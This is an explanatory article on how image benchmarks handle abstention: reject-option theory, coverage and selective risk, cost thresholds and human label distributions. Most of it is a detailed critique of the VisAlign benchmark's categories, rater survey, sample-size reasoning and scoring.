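# How image benchmarks separate pictures that must be classified, pictures that must be declined and uncertain ones

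## What it means for an image to require an answer or an abstention

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list of classes. Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are sets of test pictures, each paired with a correct response. In the usual benchmark, the correct response is always a class on the list, so a program that can't identify a picture scores at least as well by guessing as by declining to answer.

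A smaller number of benchmarks let the classifier abstain, which means returning no class. It can do this by answering "don't know", refusing, or giving a confidence score below a set threshold. These benchmarks include pictures for which abstaining is correct, and some also include pictures on which competent people disagree. VisAlign, a 2023 benchmark, calls pictures that must be classified Must-Act, those that must be declined Must-Abstain, and those on which people disagree Uncertain.

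The option to abstain is much older than these benchmarks. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace most of the work on it to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Its practical appeal is still the same. In medical diagnosis, for instance, a program can handle the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a person.

A classifier might have six permitted answers: zebra, okapi (a relative of the giraffe with zebra-like stripes on its legs and haunches), horse, tiger, giraffe and elephant. It receives four pictures. The first is a sharp photograph of a whole zebra, which calls for the answer "zebra". The other three give different grounds for abstaining. The second is the same photograph blurred into a grey smear, the third is a small, sharp crop of the zebra's haunch that shows only stripes, and the fourth shows a truck where the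 zebra stood.

### Three reasons for abstaining

The truck is an out-of-class image, so any of the six names the classifier returns will be false, however good the classifier is. The smear's true name is on the list, and the photographer knows it, but the image is too poor for anyone to recognise anything in it. A viewer can see the patch of stripes clearly and rule out the elephant, but the stripes could belong to either the zebra or the okapi.

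Two properties of a picture matter for the smear and the stripes. Clarity is how well a viewer can make out the visible part of the object, and blur, noise and darkness lower it. Quantity of visual evidence is how much of the object the picture shows, and cropping or an obstacle in front of the object lowers it. Losing either can make the evidence ambiguous or useless. A mild blur or a crop to the haunch may leave a viewer hesitating between a zebra and a horse, while a heavier blur or a crop to a few pixels leaves no candidates. Because ambiguous evidence shades into useless evidence, a designer who wants to separate them has to choose a cutoff on a continuous scale.

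Neither property has any bearing on the truck's status. A sharper, fuller photograph of a truck is only more plainly a truck. Blurring it may hide the fact that it is off the list, but does not put it on the list. What would change its status is an edit to the list itself: add "truck" and the same photograph demands an answer. (The list matters to the stripes as well. Strike out "okapi" and "zebra" becomes the only permitted name that fits, although a viewer who knows about okapis would still have doubts.)

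The research literature more often uses two categories. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot determine the right relation between picture and class, from novelty rejection, where the picture is too unlike the training data. The stripes belong under ambiguity and the truck under novelty. The smear could belong under either, because blur removes the features that would separate the classes and also makes the picture unlike the sharp photographs the model trained on.

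A deeper mismatch is that the survey's categories describe when a particular model is likely to be wrong, while a benchmark's must-abstain group implies that abstention is right for whoever looks at the picture. For example, a classifier trained only on side views has good reason to abstain on a clear picture of a zebra taken from directly overhead, but a benchmark that puts the picture in its must-classify group will still mark the abstention as a failure.

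Conformal prediction makes some of these reasons visible in a classifier's output by returning a set of plausible classes instead of a single class. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains the method with image examples. The user takes perhaps 500 fresh labelled images, records the score that the classifier gives to the true class of each, and finds the cutoff that about 90 per cent of those scores exceed. For a new image, the output is every class that scores above the cutoff. Harder images tend to get larger sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use these sets to decide when to abstain if there are only two classes. A set with one class is an answer, a set with both is an ambiguity rejection, and an empty set is a novelty rejection.

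Under that scheme, the image of stripes should produce a set containing both zebra and okapi, and the image of the truck should produce an empty set. The empty set isn't guaranteed, though. The 90 per cent guarantee is that the set will contain the true class, and it applies to new images from the same source as the calibration images. A truck belongs to none of the six classes, so its set could still contain "elephant" alone.

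### Coverage and selective risk

Most classifiers that abstain do it by a threshold. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, describe the standard arrangement: a classifier, a function that assigns each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1, and a minimum confidence below which the system abstains. The commonest confidence function is simply the highest score that the network gives to any class. Two numbers then describe how the system performs:

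- coverage = images answered ÷ all images
- selective risk = wrong answers ÷ images answered

Here are ten images with invented results for the six-animal classifier, in order of confidence. Any animal name counts as wrong for the truck.

| Image | Best guess | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear zebra | zebra | 0.99 | yes |
| Clear tiger | tiger | 0.97 | yes |
| Clear elephant | elephant | 0.96 | yes |
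| Clear giraffe | giraffe | 0.95 | yes |
| Truck | elephant | 0.93 | no |
| Clear horse | horse | 0.91 | yes |
| Zebra half behind a bush | zebra | 0.80 | yes |
| Okapi in poor light | okapi | 0.70 | yes |
| Patch of zebra stripes | okapi | 0.55 | no |
| Zebra blurred to a smear | elephant | 0.30 | no |

If the classifier must answer everything, coverage is 10/10 = 1 and selective risk is 3/10 = 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, it answers eight images and gets only the truck wrong, so coverage falls to 0.8 and selective risk to 1/8 = 0.125. A stricter threshold can also raise the risk. At 0.9, the classifier answers six images and still gets the truck wrong, so selective risk rises to 1/6, about 0.167. The classifier declines the truck only when the threshold is above 0.93, which leaves four answers, a selective risk of 0 and a coverage of 0.4.

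A user therefore has to decide whether low risk or high coverage matters more. Pugnana and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The user can cap the risk and maximize coverage; with a cap of 0.1, this classifier can answer four of the ten images. Or the user can set a minimum coverage and minimize risk; a minimum of 0.7 leads to the threshold of 0.6 and a risk of 0.125. When they compared 18 methods of abstaining on 44 datasets, no method was clearly better than the rest, and the best choice depended on the user's aim.

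Coverage and selective risk also don't show which images the system declined. Suppose a second classifier declines the truck and the smear, labels the stripes an okapi and gets everything else right. Its coverage is 0.8 and its selective risk 0.125, the same as the first classifier's at a threshold of 0.6, but the first classifier labels a truck an elephant. Scoring each group of images separately reveals this difference, but only if the test set includes images from each group. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore ask that test data contain examples of whatever type of rejection is of interest.

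The smear also raises a scoring problem. If the classifier had guessed "zebra", ordinary selective risk would have counted the guess as correct, because the animal in front of the camera was a zebra. A benchmark that puts the smear in its must-abstain group would count the same guess as an error.

### When an answer is worth the risk

How confident should a system be before it answers? That depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose *c* points and an abstention earn 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

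*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*.

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *c* points and an abstention scores 0, then answering with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). This is higher than the score for abstaining exactly when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 0.5 for *c* = 1 and 0.9 for *c* = 9. An ordinary accuracy test has *c* = 0, so guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right.

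*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for testing language models, but derives the penalty from the confidence threshold. The examiner first chooses the confidence *t* that an answer should need, then sets the penalty for a mistake at *t*/(1 − *t*). (At *t* = 0.75 that gives 3, although the paper prints 2.) The paper proposes stating the threshold in the test instructions to tell the system how heavily mistakes are penalized.

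Chow's own version penalizes the abstention instead. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that with a rejection cost of 0.2, the classifier should answer only when one class has a probability above 0.8. The two versions are consistent. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + *c*, so the relative cost of abstaining is 1/(1 + *c*), and a rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to *c* = 4. The paper adds that the exact probability is not needed. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96, for example, are both above 0.8 and lead to the same decision.

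In the zebra example, when the stripes are equally likely to come from a zebra or an okapi, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if *c* is below 1. For the smear, a blind guess among six animals is right one time in six, so answering is better only if *c* is below 0.2. For the truck, *p* is 0, so abstaining is better under any positive penalty. Whether a model should abstain on a degraded or ambiguous picture therefore depends partly on how severely the designer penalizes errors, but it should abstain on an out-of-class picture whatever the penalty.

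The rule also works only if *p* is a real probability. With *c* = 9 and the matching threshold of 0.9, the classifier gets five of the ten images right and one wrong, for a total of 5 − 9 = −4, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by abstaining on everything. The error was labelling the truck "elephant" with a score of 0.93, which was not a real probability. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that a network's scores are not guaranteed to be good estimates and may be badly overfit.

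A system can also have sound confidence but fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a test for this in language models, with the same payoffs. The model states its confidence and chooses whether to answer or abstain, and the researchers then check whether that choice fits the stated confidence.

### One correct label, or a distribution of labels

So far each picture has had one correct response, its gold label. Suppose ten people look at the patch of stripes, and six say it shows a zebra, three say an okapi and one says that nobody could tell. If the benchmark's designer records only the majority answer, the patch gets the gold label "zebra", the same as the sharp photograph of the whole animal, and the data no longer show the disagreement. The designer can instead keep the label distribution, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and compare the classifier's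 behaviour with that.

The ten replies contain two kinds of disagreement. People who say zebra and people who say okapi disagree about the class, which is class confusion. The person who says nobody could tell disagrees with the other nine about whether the picture is recognisable, which is recognisability uncertainty. A questionnaire that offers only the six animal names would force the tenth person to pick one, and the recognisability uncertainty would appear in the data as class confusion.

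There is a theoretical case for distributions. Hendrickx and colleagues allow that the true relation between picture and class may be non-deterministic, so that the same visible features sometimes go with one class and sometimes with another. If a patch of haunch looks the same on two kinds of animal, for example, training on more such patches will not help a model tell them apart.

The share of raters who choose a label differs from the probability that the label is right. Because photographs of okapis are rare, a patch like this one might come from a zebra 95 times in 100 even when three people in ten say okapi. The cost rule uses the probability, and at *c* = 9 this changes the result, because 0.95 exceeds the threshold of 0.9 and the raters' share of 0.6 does not. The shares are also imprecise with only ten raters, since one person choosing differently would have changed a share by 0.1.

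### How suddenly people stop recognising an object

If human judgement decides which pictures are recognisable, it matters how that judgement changes as a picture loses information. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) report the best-known experiment on this in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*. They began with ten greyscale images, each of an object from a different class, and reduced them step by step. Each patch had five slightly reduced descendants, made by cropping it or lowering its resolution. If people recognised a patch, the researchers tested its descendants on new people. They stopped at what they call a minimal recognisable configuration, a patch that people reliably recognise but whose five descendants all have recognition rates below 50 per cent.

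About 14,000 online participants viewed 3,553 patches between them, with no time limit. Each person saw only one patch from each image, so nobody could carry over knowledge from a fuller view. For each minimal patch, Ullman and colleagues measured the largest difference between its recognition rate and that of any of its five descendants. These differences averaged 0.57. With a difference of that size, a patch that 80 people in 100 recognise would have a slightly smaller or coarser descendant that only 23 recognise.

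The procedure guarantees some drop in recognition because it searches for the point where recognition crosses 50 per cent, and using the worst of five descendants makes the drop larger. But a drop from 52 to 48 per cent would also have met the definition, so its size is a real finding. Such a large drop occurs near the limit of recognisability. A picture of the whole object contains redundant information, so a similar loss has little effect. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that minimal images arise for people only when the visible area of the object is small.

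Ullman and colleagues also concluded that people use visual features that computer models lack, because the models showed no comparable drop on the same patches. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. The earlier comparison found a gap of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models, but it used patches selected by human performance. Funke and colleagues ran the same kind of search with a neural network in place of the human viewers and found a gap of 0.99 on the original images, even though they measured it against the best-performing descendant rather than the worst. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) also report sharp drops for a computational version of the minimal patches in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*. The objection seems right, because networks also show sharp drops in recognition, but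 at different patches.

Fixed cropping rules are risky for benchmark designers because people can recognize the object in one picture but not in another that is cropped only slightly differently. A rule such as "at least a third of the object must be visible" is therefore a poor substitute for showing people the finished picture and asking them what it is.

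## VisAlign: how 900 images were sorted into three groups

Lee, Kim and colleagues built *VisAlign* in 2023 to measure how closely an image classifier's responses match people's, including when people would decline to answer. They sorted its 900 test images into Must-Act, Must-Abstain and Uncertain groups. Each Must-Act or Must-Abstain image has a gold label, while each Uncertain image has a label distribution from a survey. They built a second set of 900 images in the same way, so that developers could practise on one set and submit their models for testing on the other.

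*VisAlign* says in its conference abstract that the groups depend on the quantity and clarity of the visual information in an image. That phrase is missing from the final paper's abstract, and it fits only the Uncertain group. The Must-Act and Must-Abstain images are clear, and they differ in whether they show a realistic-looking animal from the class list.

### Ten mammals

Lee and colleagues wanted classes with boundaries that nobody could dispute, which ruled out most everyday objects. For example, a dictionary definition of a car as a vehicle with an engine, four wheels and a few seats also covers trucks, but the popular image dataset CIFAR-10 treats automobiles and trucks as separate classes. This overlap is a bigger problem in a benchmark with a must-abstain group than in an ordinary one, because the designer has to decide whether a model shown a pickup truck should answer "automobile"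 or abstain.

VisAlign bases its classes on biological taxonomy because specialists have spent decades defining the boundaries between species. The aim was to pick animals that fall under one scientific name, look different from other species, can be identified from a single picture and are familiar enough for an online survey. The ten classes are tiger, rhinoceros, camel, giraffe, elephant, zebra, gorilla, kangaroo, bear and human. Two zoologists revised and checked the list.

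The classes follow taxonomy less strictly than that account suggests. Tiger is a single species, but elephant covers two and zebra three. The kangaroo class includes wallabies and spans four genera (a genus is the rank above species). Lee and colleagues give the genus *Ursus* for bears, but their list of members includes the giant panda, which zoologists place in a genus of its own, and the survey option reads "Bear or Giant Panda". Donkeys share a genus with zebras but don't count as zebras. The classes are still usable because the paper lists the members of each one, but a developer has to consult that list rather than a zoology textbook to learn which animals belong.

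### The eight categories

The three groups divide further into eight categories.

| Category | Group | Images | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must-Act | 100 | Ordinary photographs of the ten mammals | ImageNet-1K, images.cv |
| 2 | Must-Act | 100 | Listed animals in unlikely places | Stable Diffusion |
| 3 | Must-Act | 100 | Category 1 photographs with noise designed to fool classifiers | Category 1 |
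| 4 | Must-Abstain | 100 | Other animals, objects and textures | ImageNet-1K, a texture dataset, a Caltech object dataset |
| 5 | Must-Abstain | 100 | Hybrids of two animals | Stable Diffusion |
| 6 | Must-Abstain | 100 | Close relatives of the ten mammals | ImageNet-21K |
| 7 | Must-Abstain | 100 | Drawings, sculptures and other styles that are not photo-realistic | DomainNet, ImageNet-R |
| 8 | Uncertain | 200 | Cropped or corrupted photographs of the ten mammals | ImageNet-21K |

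ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and Stable Diffusion is a program that generates pictures from written descriptions.

A person would immediately recognise the animals in all three Must-Act categories. The categories differ in what might mislead a program. Classifiers sometimes rely on the background instead of the animal, so for Category 2 Lee and colleagues generated realistic images of animals on the moon, underwater, inside an office or on a volcano. For Category 3 they used the fast gradient sign method, which uses an existing classifier's internals to calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction.

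Of the four pictures from the previous section, the sharp zebra belongs in Category 1 and the truck in Category 4. The blurred zebra and the patch of stripes both belong in Category 8, although the first is unclear and the second shows too little. A lack of visible evidence never puts an image in the Must-Abstain group, so a zebra blurred beyond recognition would still be Uncertain, with a label distribution in which nearly everyone abstains. A sharp photograph of an okapi would go in Category 6 because VisAlign lists the giraffe but not the okapi, its relative.

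Category 6 tests whether a classifier can decline an image of something that resembles one of its classes, such as a donkey that it might mistake for a zebra. The rule is easy to apply for anyone who knows both animals, but someone who doesn't may see a donkey clearly and still misname it.

The hybrids in Category 5 are harder to justify as a group. They test whether a classifier uses the whole animal or only one part of it. Lee and colleagues illustrate the category with an elephant's head and two limbs on the body of a zebra, which neither name alone would describe. But in the written descriptions they gave Stable Diffusion, the second animal was one that is not on the list, such as an eagle, a fish or an alligator. A tiger with an eagle's head contains only one listed animal, and a viewer might reasonably call it a strange tiger. Blends also come in degrees. A tiger with a very slight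 resemblance to a fish is still a tiger, so someone has to judge how much of another animal is too much.

The authors made these judgements themselves for all 700 Must-Act and Must-Abstain images, without surveying anyone. They looked through every test image, made sure it contained only one object, removed doubtful cases and cross-checked the final selection. They concede that no sharp boundary separates clear images from uncertain ones, and that somebody might still disagree with a label.

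*VisAlign* (2023) withholds the gold labels of its 900 test images and invites developers to submit predictions to a leaderboard. Many of the labels are still easy to work out from the public dataset card. The card gives the category number of every image, which reveals that the 400 images in Categories 4 to 7 call for abstention, and the file names in Category 1 start with the animal, as in "bear11.jpg". The leaderboard's reliability therefore depends partly on developers not using this information.

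### Why a drawing of an elephant counts as out-of-class

Category 7 contains representations of animals, such as a drawing of an elephant, a sculpture of a giraffe or a zebra on a piece of clothing. Lee and colleagues require models to abstain on all of them. They argue that without a rule about photo-realism, the boundary of each class would be unclear, because someone could claim that a box with four sticks underneath and a wavy line at the side is an elephant.

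Some of these pictures come from ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions where the correct response is to name the object shown. In VisAlign, a picture must also look like a photograph of an animal to belong to that animal's class. A classifier that answers "elephant" to a clear drawing of an elephant is therefore right on ImageNet-R but wrong on VisAlign.

The rule suits some uses. A wildlife camera that counts elephants shouldn't count one on a poster. But the authors' reason for the rule applies only to borderline drawings, such as a box on sticks, and not to a careful pencil drawing of an elephant. They could have asked raters about the borderline drawings, as they did with blurred photographs. They also say that most people would abstain on pictures that lack photo-realism, but they did not test this. It seems unlikely, because most people who haven't been told the rule will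 call a good drawing of an elephant an elephant.

A classifier may not have learned the rule either, because the training set that Lee and colleagues supply contains only ordinary photographs, 1,250 for each class, and no examples that show whether drawings count. When a classifier names the animal in a Category 7 image, it may have recognised the drawing correctly and followed the ImageNet-R convention.

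"Photo-realistic" here describes how a picture looks, not where it came from. A Stable Diffusion image of a giraffe on an iceberg is a Must-Act image, while a photograph of a stone giraffe is a Must-Abstain image.

### The survey behind the Uncertain group

Every Uncertain image began as a clear photograph of one of the ten mammals. Lee and colleagues cropped some at various sizes and positions. They corrupted each of the others in one of 15 ways taken from ImageNet-C, an earlier benchmark of degraded photographs. These include frosted-glass blur, brightness changes, pixelation and weather effects. The severity of the damage ranges from 1 to 10.

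An image belongs to the Uncertain group because of how the designers altered it, whether or not people disagree about its label. A tiger image with the mildest corruption stays in the group even if every rater says "tiger", so the label distribution has to show how uncertain each image is.

To obtain the distributions, VisAlign recruited 134 people per image through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each rater chose either one of the ten mammals or "none of the above, uncertain, or unrecognizable", which counts as abstention.

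Each rater saw 35 images. Ten were distractors, pictures of things not on the list, corrupted in the same ways as the others. Without them, a rater might notice that every dark picture contained one of the ten mammals and start guessing. Lee and colleagues also used the distractors to catch careless raters, discarding all responses from anyone who named a mammal when the picture plainly showed something else, such as a cup or a truck.

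VisAlign measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.91 when the same rater saw the same image twice. Between different raters it was 0.80, which is high for a group of supposedly uncertain images. With eleven options, chance agreement is at least 1/11, so a kappa of 0.80 means that two raters chosen at random gave the same answer at least 82 per cent of the time (0.80 × 10/11 + 1/11 ≈ 0.82). Agreement would be roughly the same if nine raters in ten chose the same option on every image. Many of the images must therefore have been recognisable to nearly everyone or to almost nobody.

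The instructions also affected the responses. Lee and colleagues told raters to name a mammal only if they were certain, but the raters didn't share a threshold of the kind the cost rule uses. Someone who was 80 per cent sure of a tiger might name it, while someone equally sure might abstain, so the distribution reflects people's caution as well as their eyesight.

Raters were also supposed to abstain if they were unsure which label applied. A rater who hesitated between a tiger and a zebra should therefore have chosen the eleventh option, as should a rater who could see nothing at all. This weakens one of VisAlign's main claims, that its dataset records recognisability uncertainty as well as class confusion. The dataset does allow for both, unlike earlier ones such as CIFAR-10H, whose human labels are spread over the classes alone. But an abstention in VisAlign can mean "I can't make anything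 out", "I can't decide between two animals" or "this is some other animal", and the label distribution counts all three together.

Lee and colleagues report that raters still struggled to choose between two or more animals, not just between one animal and abstention, on 8.5 per cent of the images in the open test set, which would be 17 of the 200. The real figure may be higher, since raters who followed the instructions would have hidden this kind of doubt.

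The instructions cause a further problem for the cropped images. They gave raters several examples of when to abstain, and one was a picture of only part of a tiger. Because of that example, a rater might have recognised a tiger from a crop of its face and still chosen the eleventh option. A high abstention rate on a crop is therefore weak evidence that people couldn't recognise the animal. The blurred and darkened images don't have this problem, so their distributions are a better guide to what people can see.

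Lee and colleagues agree that ideally they would have shown every image to 134 people, but say the time and money required made this infeasible. Raters earned 5 cents for each batch of 35 images, of which at most 25 were real test images. At that rate, raters' pay for the 1,400 unsurveyed images in the two test sets would have been only about $375, before platform fees, repeated images and rejected responses. Even a survey of Categories 5 and 7 alone would have shown whether people abstain on hybrids and drawings.

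### Why 134 raters

The number 134 comes from a standard formula for estimating a share from a sample. Suppose that a proportion *p* of all possible raters would choose "tiger" for an image, and that *n* of them take part in the survey. In about 95 per cent of samples, the observed share will be within two standard errors of *p*, where one standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)). If the designer wants this margin to be no larger than *e*, then

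2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)) ≤ *e*,

which rearranges to

*n* ≥ 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² + 1.

Lee and colleagues wanted a margin of 5 percentage points, so *e* = 0.05. They had no prior knowledge of *p*, so they set it to 1/11, as if raters would choose evenly among the eleven options. The formula then gives 4 × (1/11) × (10/11)/0.0025 + 1 = 133.2, which rounds up to 134.

But when *p* is unknown, 0.5 is the safer choice, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest there and the sample will be big enough for any share. The formula then gives 4 × 0.25/0.0025 + 1 = 401 raters. With 134 raters, the margin at *p* = 0.5 is 2√(0.25/133), or about 8.7 points, so an image that half of all people would call a tiger could easily come out at 42 or 58 per cent in the survey.

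The choice of 1/11 also oddly means that a longer class list requires fewer raters. The authors say that chest X-rays with 14 possible diseases would require at least 107 radiologists, fewer than the 134 people needed for ten mammals. With 1,000 classes, the same method would require three people. With *p* = 0.5, it would require 401 raters for a list of any length.

The 5-point margin therefore holds only for options that few or nearly all raters choose. It doesn't hold for images that split raters evenly, which are the ones an Uncertain group is most useful for. The error matters most near 50 per cent, because VisAlign's reliability score uses that point as the cutoff for treating an Uncertain image as Must-Act or Must-Abstain. Even so, 134 raters give far more precise shares than the ten in the earlier zebra example.

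The formula also assumes that raters are a random sample of the people whose perception matters. About 71 per cent of the participants were in the United States and 13 per cent in India. This skew may not matter much for familiar animals, but recruiting more people from the same marketplace wouldn't correct any bias it causes.

### Two discrepancies in the paper

The preprint leaves some doubt about which options the raters saw. Its survey instructions list hippo and pig, which aren't among the ten classes, and leave out two classes, rhinoceros and kangaroo. The final version lists rhinoceros and kangaroo, matching the eleven outputs on the dataset card. The agreement figures and participants' details are identical in both versions, so Lee and colleagues probably didn't run a new survey. The preprint most likely reproduced instructions from an earlier draft. If the raters had seen the preprint's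 list, abstention would have been their only correct option for a rhinoceros or a kangaroo.

The second discrepancy is still in the final paper. To show that 100 images per category are enough, the authors calculate Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a test agree with one another. They first mark each survey response right or wrong. The right response is the original animal if more than half the raters named it, and abstention otherwise. For *N* images,

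α = *N*/(*N* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the images ÷ variance of raters' total scores).

VisAlign reports *N* = 100, image variances that sum to 127.134 and a total variance of 976.564, which give α = 0.88, within the range of 0.75 to 0.9 that the paper describes as ideal. But the sum of 127.134 must be wrong. If a share *q* of raters get an image right, the variance for that image is *q*(1 − *q*), which can't exceed 0.25. The sum therefore can't be more than about 25 for 100 images, or about 50 for all 200 Uncertain images. If *N* and the total variance are correct, α is at least 0.98. According to the paper, a value above 0.9 may mean that the test has more items than it needs.

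This mistake doesn't affect the gold labels or the label distributions, but it removes the statistical argument for the size of the categories. That argument was already weak for the other seven categories, because Lee and colleagues had survey responses only for the Uncertain group. They assumed the result would also hold for the other categories because those images are easier. But an image that every rater gets right has zero variance and contributes nothing to alpha, so easy images can't be assumed to give the same value.

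### Should a classifier stop where people do?

VisAlign does not always use the animal in the original photograph as the gold label for a corrupted copy, even though its designers know which animal it is. Lee and colleagues argue that corruption eventually destroys the features that identify an animal. Once a picture is completely black or pure noise, a classifier that answers "elephant" cannot be responding to an elephant's features, even if the original photograph showed one. So at some level of corruption, the correct response has to change from the animal's name to abstention.

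VisAlign adds that no general rule can locate this point, because it depends on the object, the type of corruption and the individual picture. This fits the sudden drops in recognition in the experiments on minimal images. VisAlign concludes that the point can be found only by asking people who know the ten animals and can see normally.

One objection to making a classifier abstain when most people can't identify an image is that the classifier may recognise things they can't. Lee and colleagues describe such a case themselves. An elephant stands in a dark room, and only one person in 100 can tell what it is, but a classifier is 95 per cent confident that it is an elephant. When someone turns up the lights, the classifier turns out to be right.

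The VisAlign paper replies that turning up the lights is a controlled experiment, which a classifier can't run when it has to decide from a single picture. The paper also says that VisAlign is meant to test safety. Researchers should first check that a classifier is unlikely to make harmful decisions, and can then use a separate dataset to test for better-than-human vision. The paper compares this to drug development, where early trials check that a drug is safe and later ones check that it works.

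The reply is convincing when a user has only the picture and can't check the answer. People who can see nothing in a photograph can't independently catch a confident mistake, so a classifier that abstains when they would is easier to supervise. But the designers have the clean photograph and can check every answer, which is all the dark-room experiment requires.

The argument about black pictures also applies only when no information is left in them. A digital photograph can look black on a screen and still contain small differences between pixels, which a program could amplify until the elephant appears. For such a picture, the human label distribution correctly records what people see, but it doesn't show that the picture contains too little information to classify.

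The comparison with drug trials is also flawed, because VisAlign can penalise a classifier for being accurate. A classifier that correctly names an animal most raters couldn't recognise moves away from the human distribution and gets a worse alignment score. A drug's effectiveness doesn't worsen its results in a safety trial. The human standard suits VisAlign's stated aim of measuring how closely a classifier resembles people, but it is less suitable for deciding which pictures neither people nor machines should try to classify.

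## VisAlign: how the groups are scored and what the models did

VisAlign gives a classifier two scores. The first compares the classifier's probabilities for the eleven permitted answers (ten mammals and abstention) with people's answers. The second is based only on the classifier's final decision, with points deducted for naming the wrong animal. Lee and colleagues argue that the first score can be used in place of the second.

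### The distance from people's answers

For each image, the benchmark has a list *P* of eleven human shares that add up to 1. A Must-Act picture of a tiger has 1 for "tiger" and 0 for everything else, a Must-Abstain picture has 1 for abstention, and an Uncertain picture has the shares from the survey of 134 raters. The classifier supplies its own list *Q* of eleven probabilities. The score is the Hellinger distance between the lists, a standard measure in statistics:

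*h*(*P*, *Q*) = √(½ Σ(√*pᵢ* − √*qᵢ*)²).

To calculate it, take the square root of every probability, subtract the classifier's from the people's, square the eleven differences, add them up, halve the total and take the square root. The result is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Because each list adds up to 1, the formula simplifies to

*h*(*P*, *Q*) = √(1 − Σ√(*pᵢqᵢ*)).

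Lee and colleagues preferred the Hellinger distance to the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence for two reasons. The sound one is that the divergence becomes infinite if a classifier gives zero probability to an answer that people chose, while the Hellinger distance never exceeds 1.

The other reason is that the Hellinger distance supposedly takes account of every answer, even when the human list has a single 1. The paper's example has three possible answers, a human list of [1, 0, 0] and two models, [0.3, 0, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.4, 0.3]. The paper says the models have the same divergence but different Hellinger distances, but their Hellinger distances are equal. For both models, two of the three products in the sum are zero, which leaves √(1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.548, so each distance is √(1 − 0.548) ≈ 0.67.

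The claim is in both the preprint and the final version, and the formula printed in both may explain it. That formula adds up the differences between the square roots without first squaring each difference, which gives 0.91 for one model and 1.15 for the other. But Lee and colleagues also write that the distance lies between 0 and 1, and none of the distances they report exceeds 1, even for classifiers that gave almost no probability to the right answer. They therefore probably calculated the standard distance and misprinted the formula.

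All 700 Must-Act and Must-Abstain images have a single gold label, so the distance depends only on the probability *q* the model gives that label and equals √(1 − √*q*). As a rough guide to the results, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to 98 per cent on the right answer, 0.5 to 56 per cent and 0.8 to 13 per cent. A classifier that ignored the picture and spread its probability evenly over the eleven answers would score 0.84.

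For a clear image, the Hellinger distance doesn't reflect whether a classifier gives its remaining probability to abstention or to wrong labels. Lee and colleagues describe two classifiers shown a clear tiger. Both give 0.7 to "tiger", but one gives the remaining 0.3 to abstention and the other divides it among zebra, elephant and giraffe. The distance is 0.40 for both. Lee and colleagues themselves say a good measure should distinguish the two, and most users would agree, because probability on abstention pushes a classifier towards abstaining, while probability on other animals pushes it towards a mistake.

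The full distribution can make a difference only for the 200 Uncertain images. Suppose 60 per cent of raters call a blurred picture a tiger and 40 per cent abstain. A classifier that gives 0.6 to "tiger" and 0.4 to abstention has a distance of 0, while one that gives 0.6 to "tiger" and 0.4 to "zebra" has a distance of √(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.63. Even among the Uncertain images, the full distribution matters only where raters disagreed, and their high overall agreement suggests that they mostly agreed on many of them.

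The paper's overall distance is a plain average of the eight category averages. The Uncertain group therefore has an eighth of the weight, although it contains two-ninths of the images. The four Must-Abstain categories together have half the weight.

### Points for the final decision

For the reliability score, the eleven probabilities for each image become one action. If the probability of abstention is above a set threshold, the classifier abstains. Otherwise it names the animal with the highest probability. The classifier earns or loses points for each image, and its score is the total over all 900 images.

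| How the benchmark treats the image | What the classifier does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Must-Act | Names the right animal | +1 |
| Must-Act | Names a wrong animal | −*c* |
| Must-Act | Abstains | 0 |
| Must-Abstain | Abstains | +1 |
| Must-Abstain | Names the animal in the original photograph (Uncertain images only) | 0 |
| Must-Abstain | Names any other animal | −*c* |

An Uncertain image counts as Must-Act if more than half the raters named the animal in the original photograph, and as Must-Abstain otherwise. Users can change this 0.5 cutoff. Applying a cutoff discards most of the information the survey collected. For example, abstaining earns no points if 51 per cent of raters see a tiger, but a full point if 49 per cent do.

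Because the survey is least precise near this cutoff, chance may put some images on the wrong side. On one side, abstaining earns 1 point and naming the original animal earns 0, and on the other these rewards are swapped. Naming any other animal loses *c* points on both sides, so a wrongly sorted image can change the total by at most one point.

The payoffs extend the cost rule from the first section by rewarding correct abstentions. Even when *c* is 0, a classifier that guesses an animal for a picture of a truck scores one point less than if it had abstained.

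Lee and colleagues set *c* to 0, 450 and 900. One misclassification cancels *c* correct responses, although they describe *c* the other way round, as the number of misclassifications that correspond to one accurate classification. At *c* = 900, a classifier that gets 899 images right and one wrong scores −1. At *c* = 450, one that gets 898 right and two wrong scores −2. They treat a score of 0 or more as meeting the user's minimum standard of reliability, so at *c* = 450 the standard allows at most one mistake in 900 images. The negative scores they report are therefore close to inevitable, and are a poor measure of how unreliable a classifier is.

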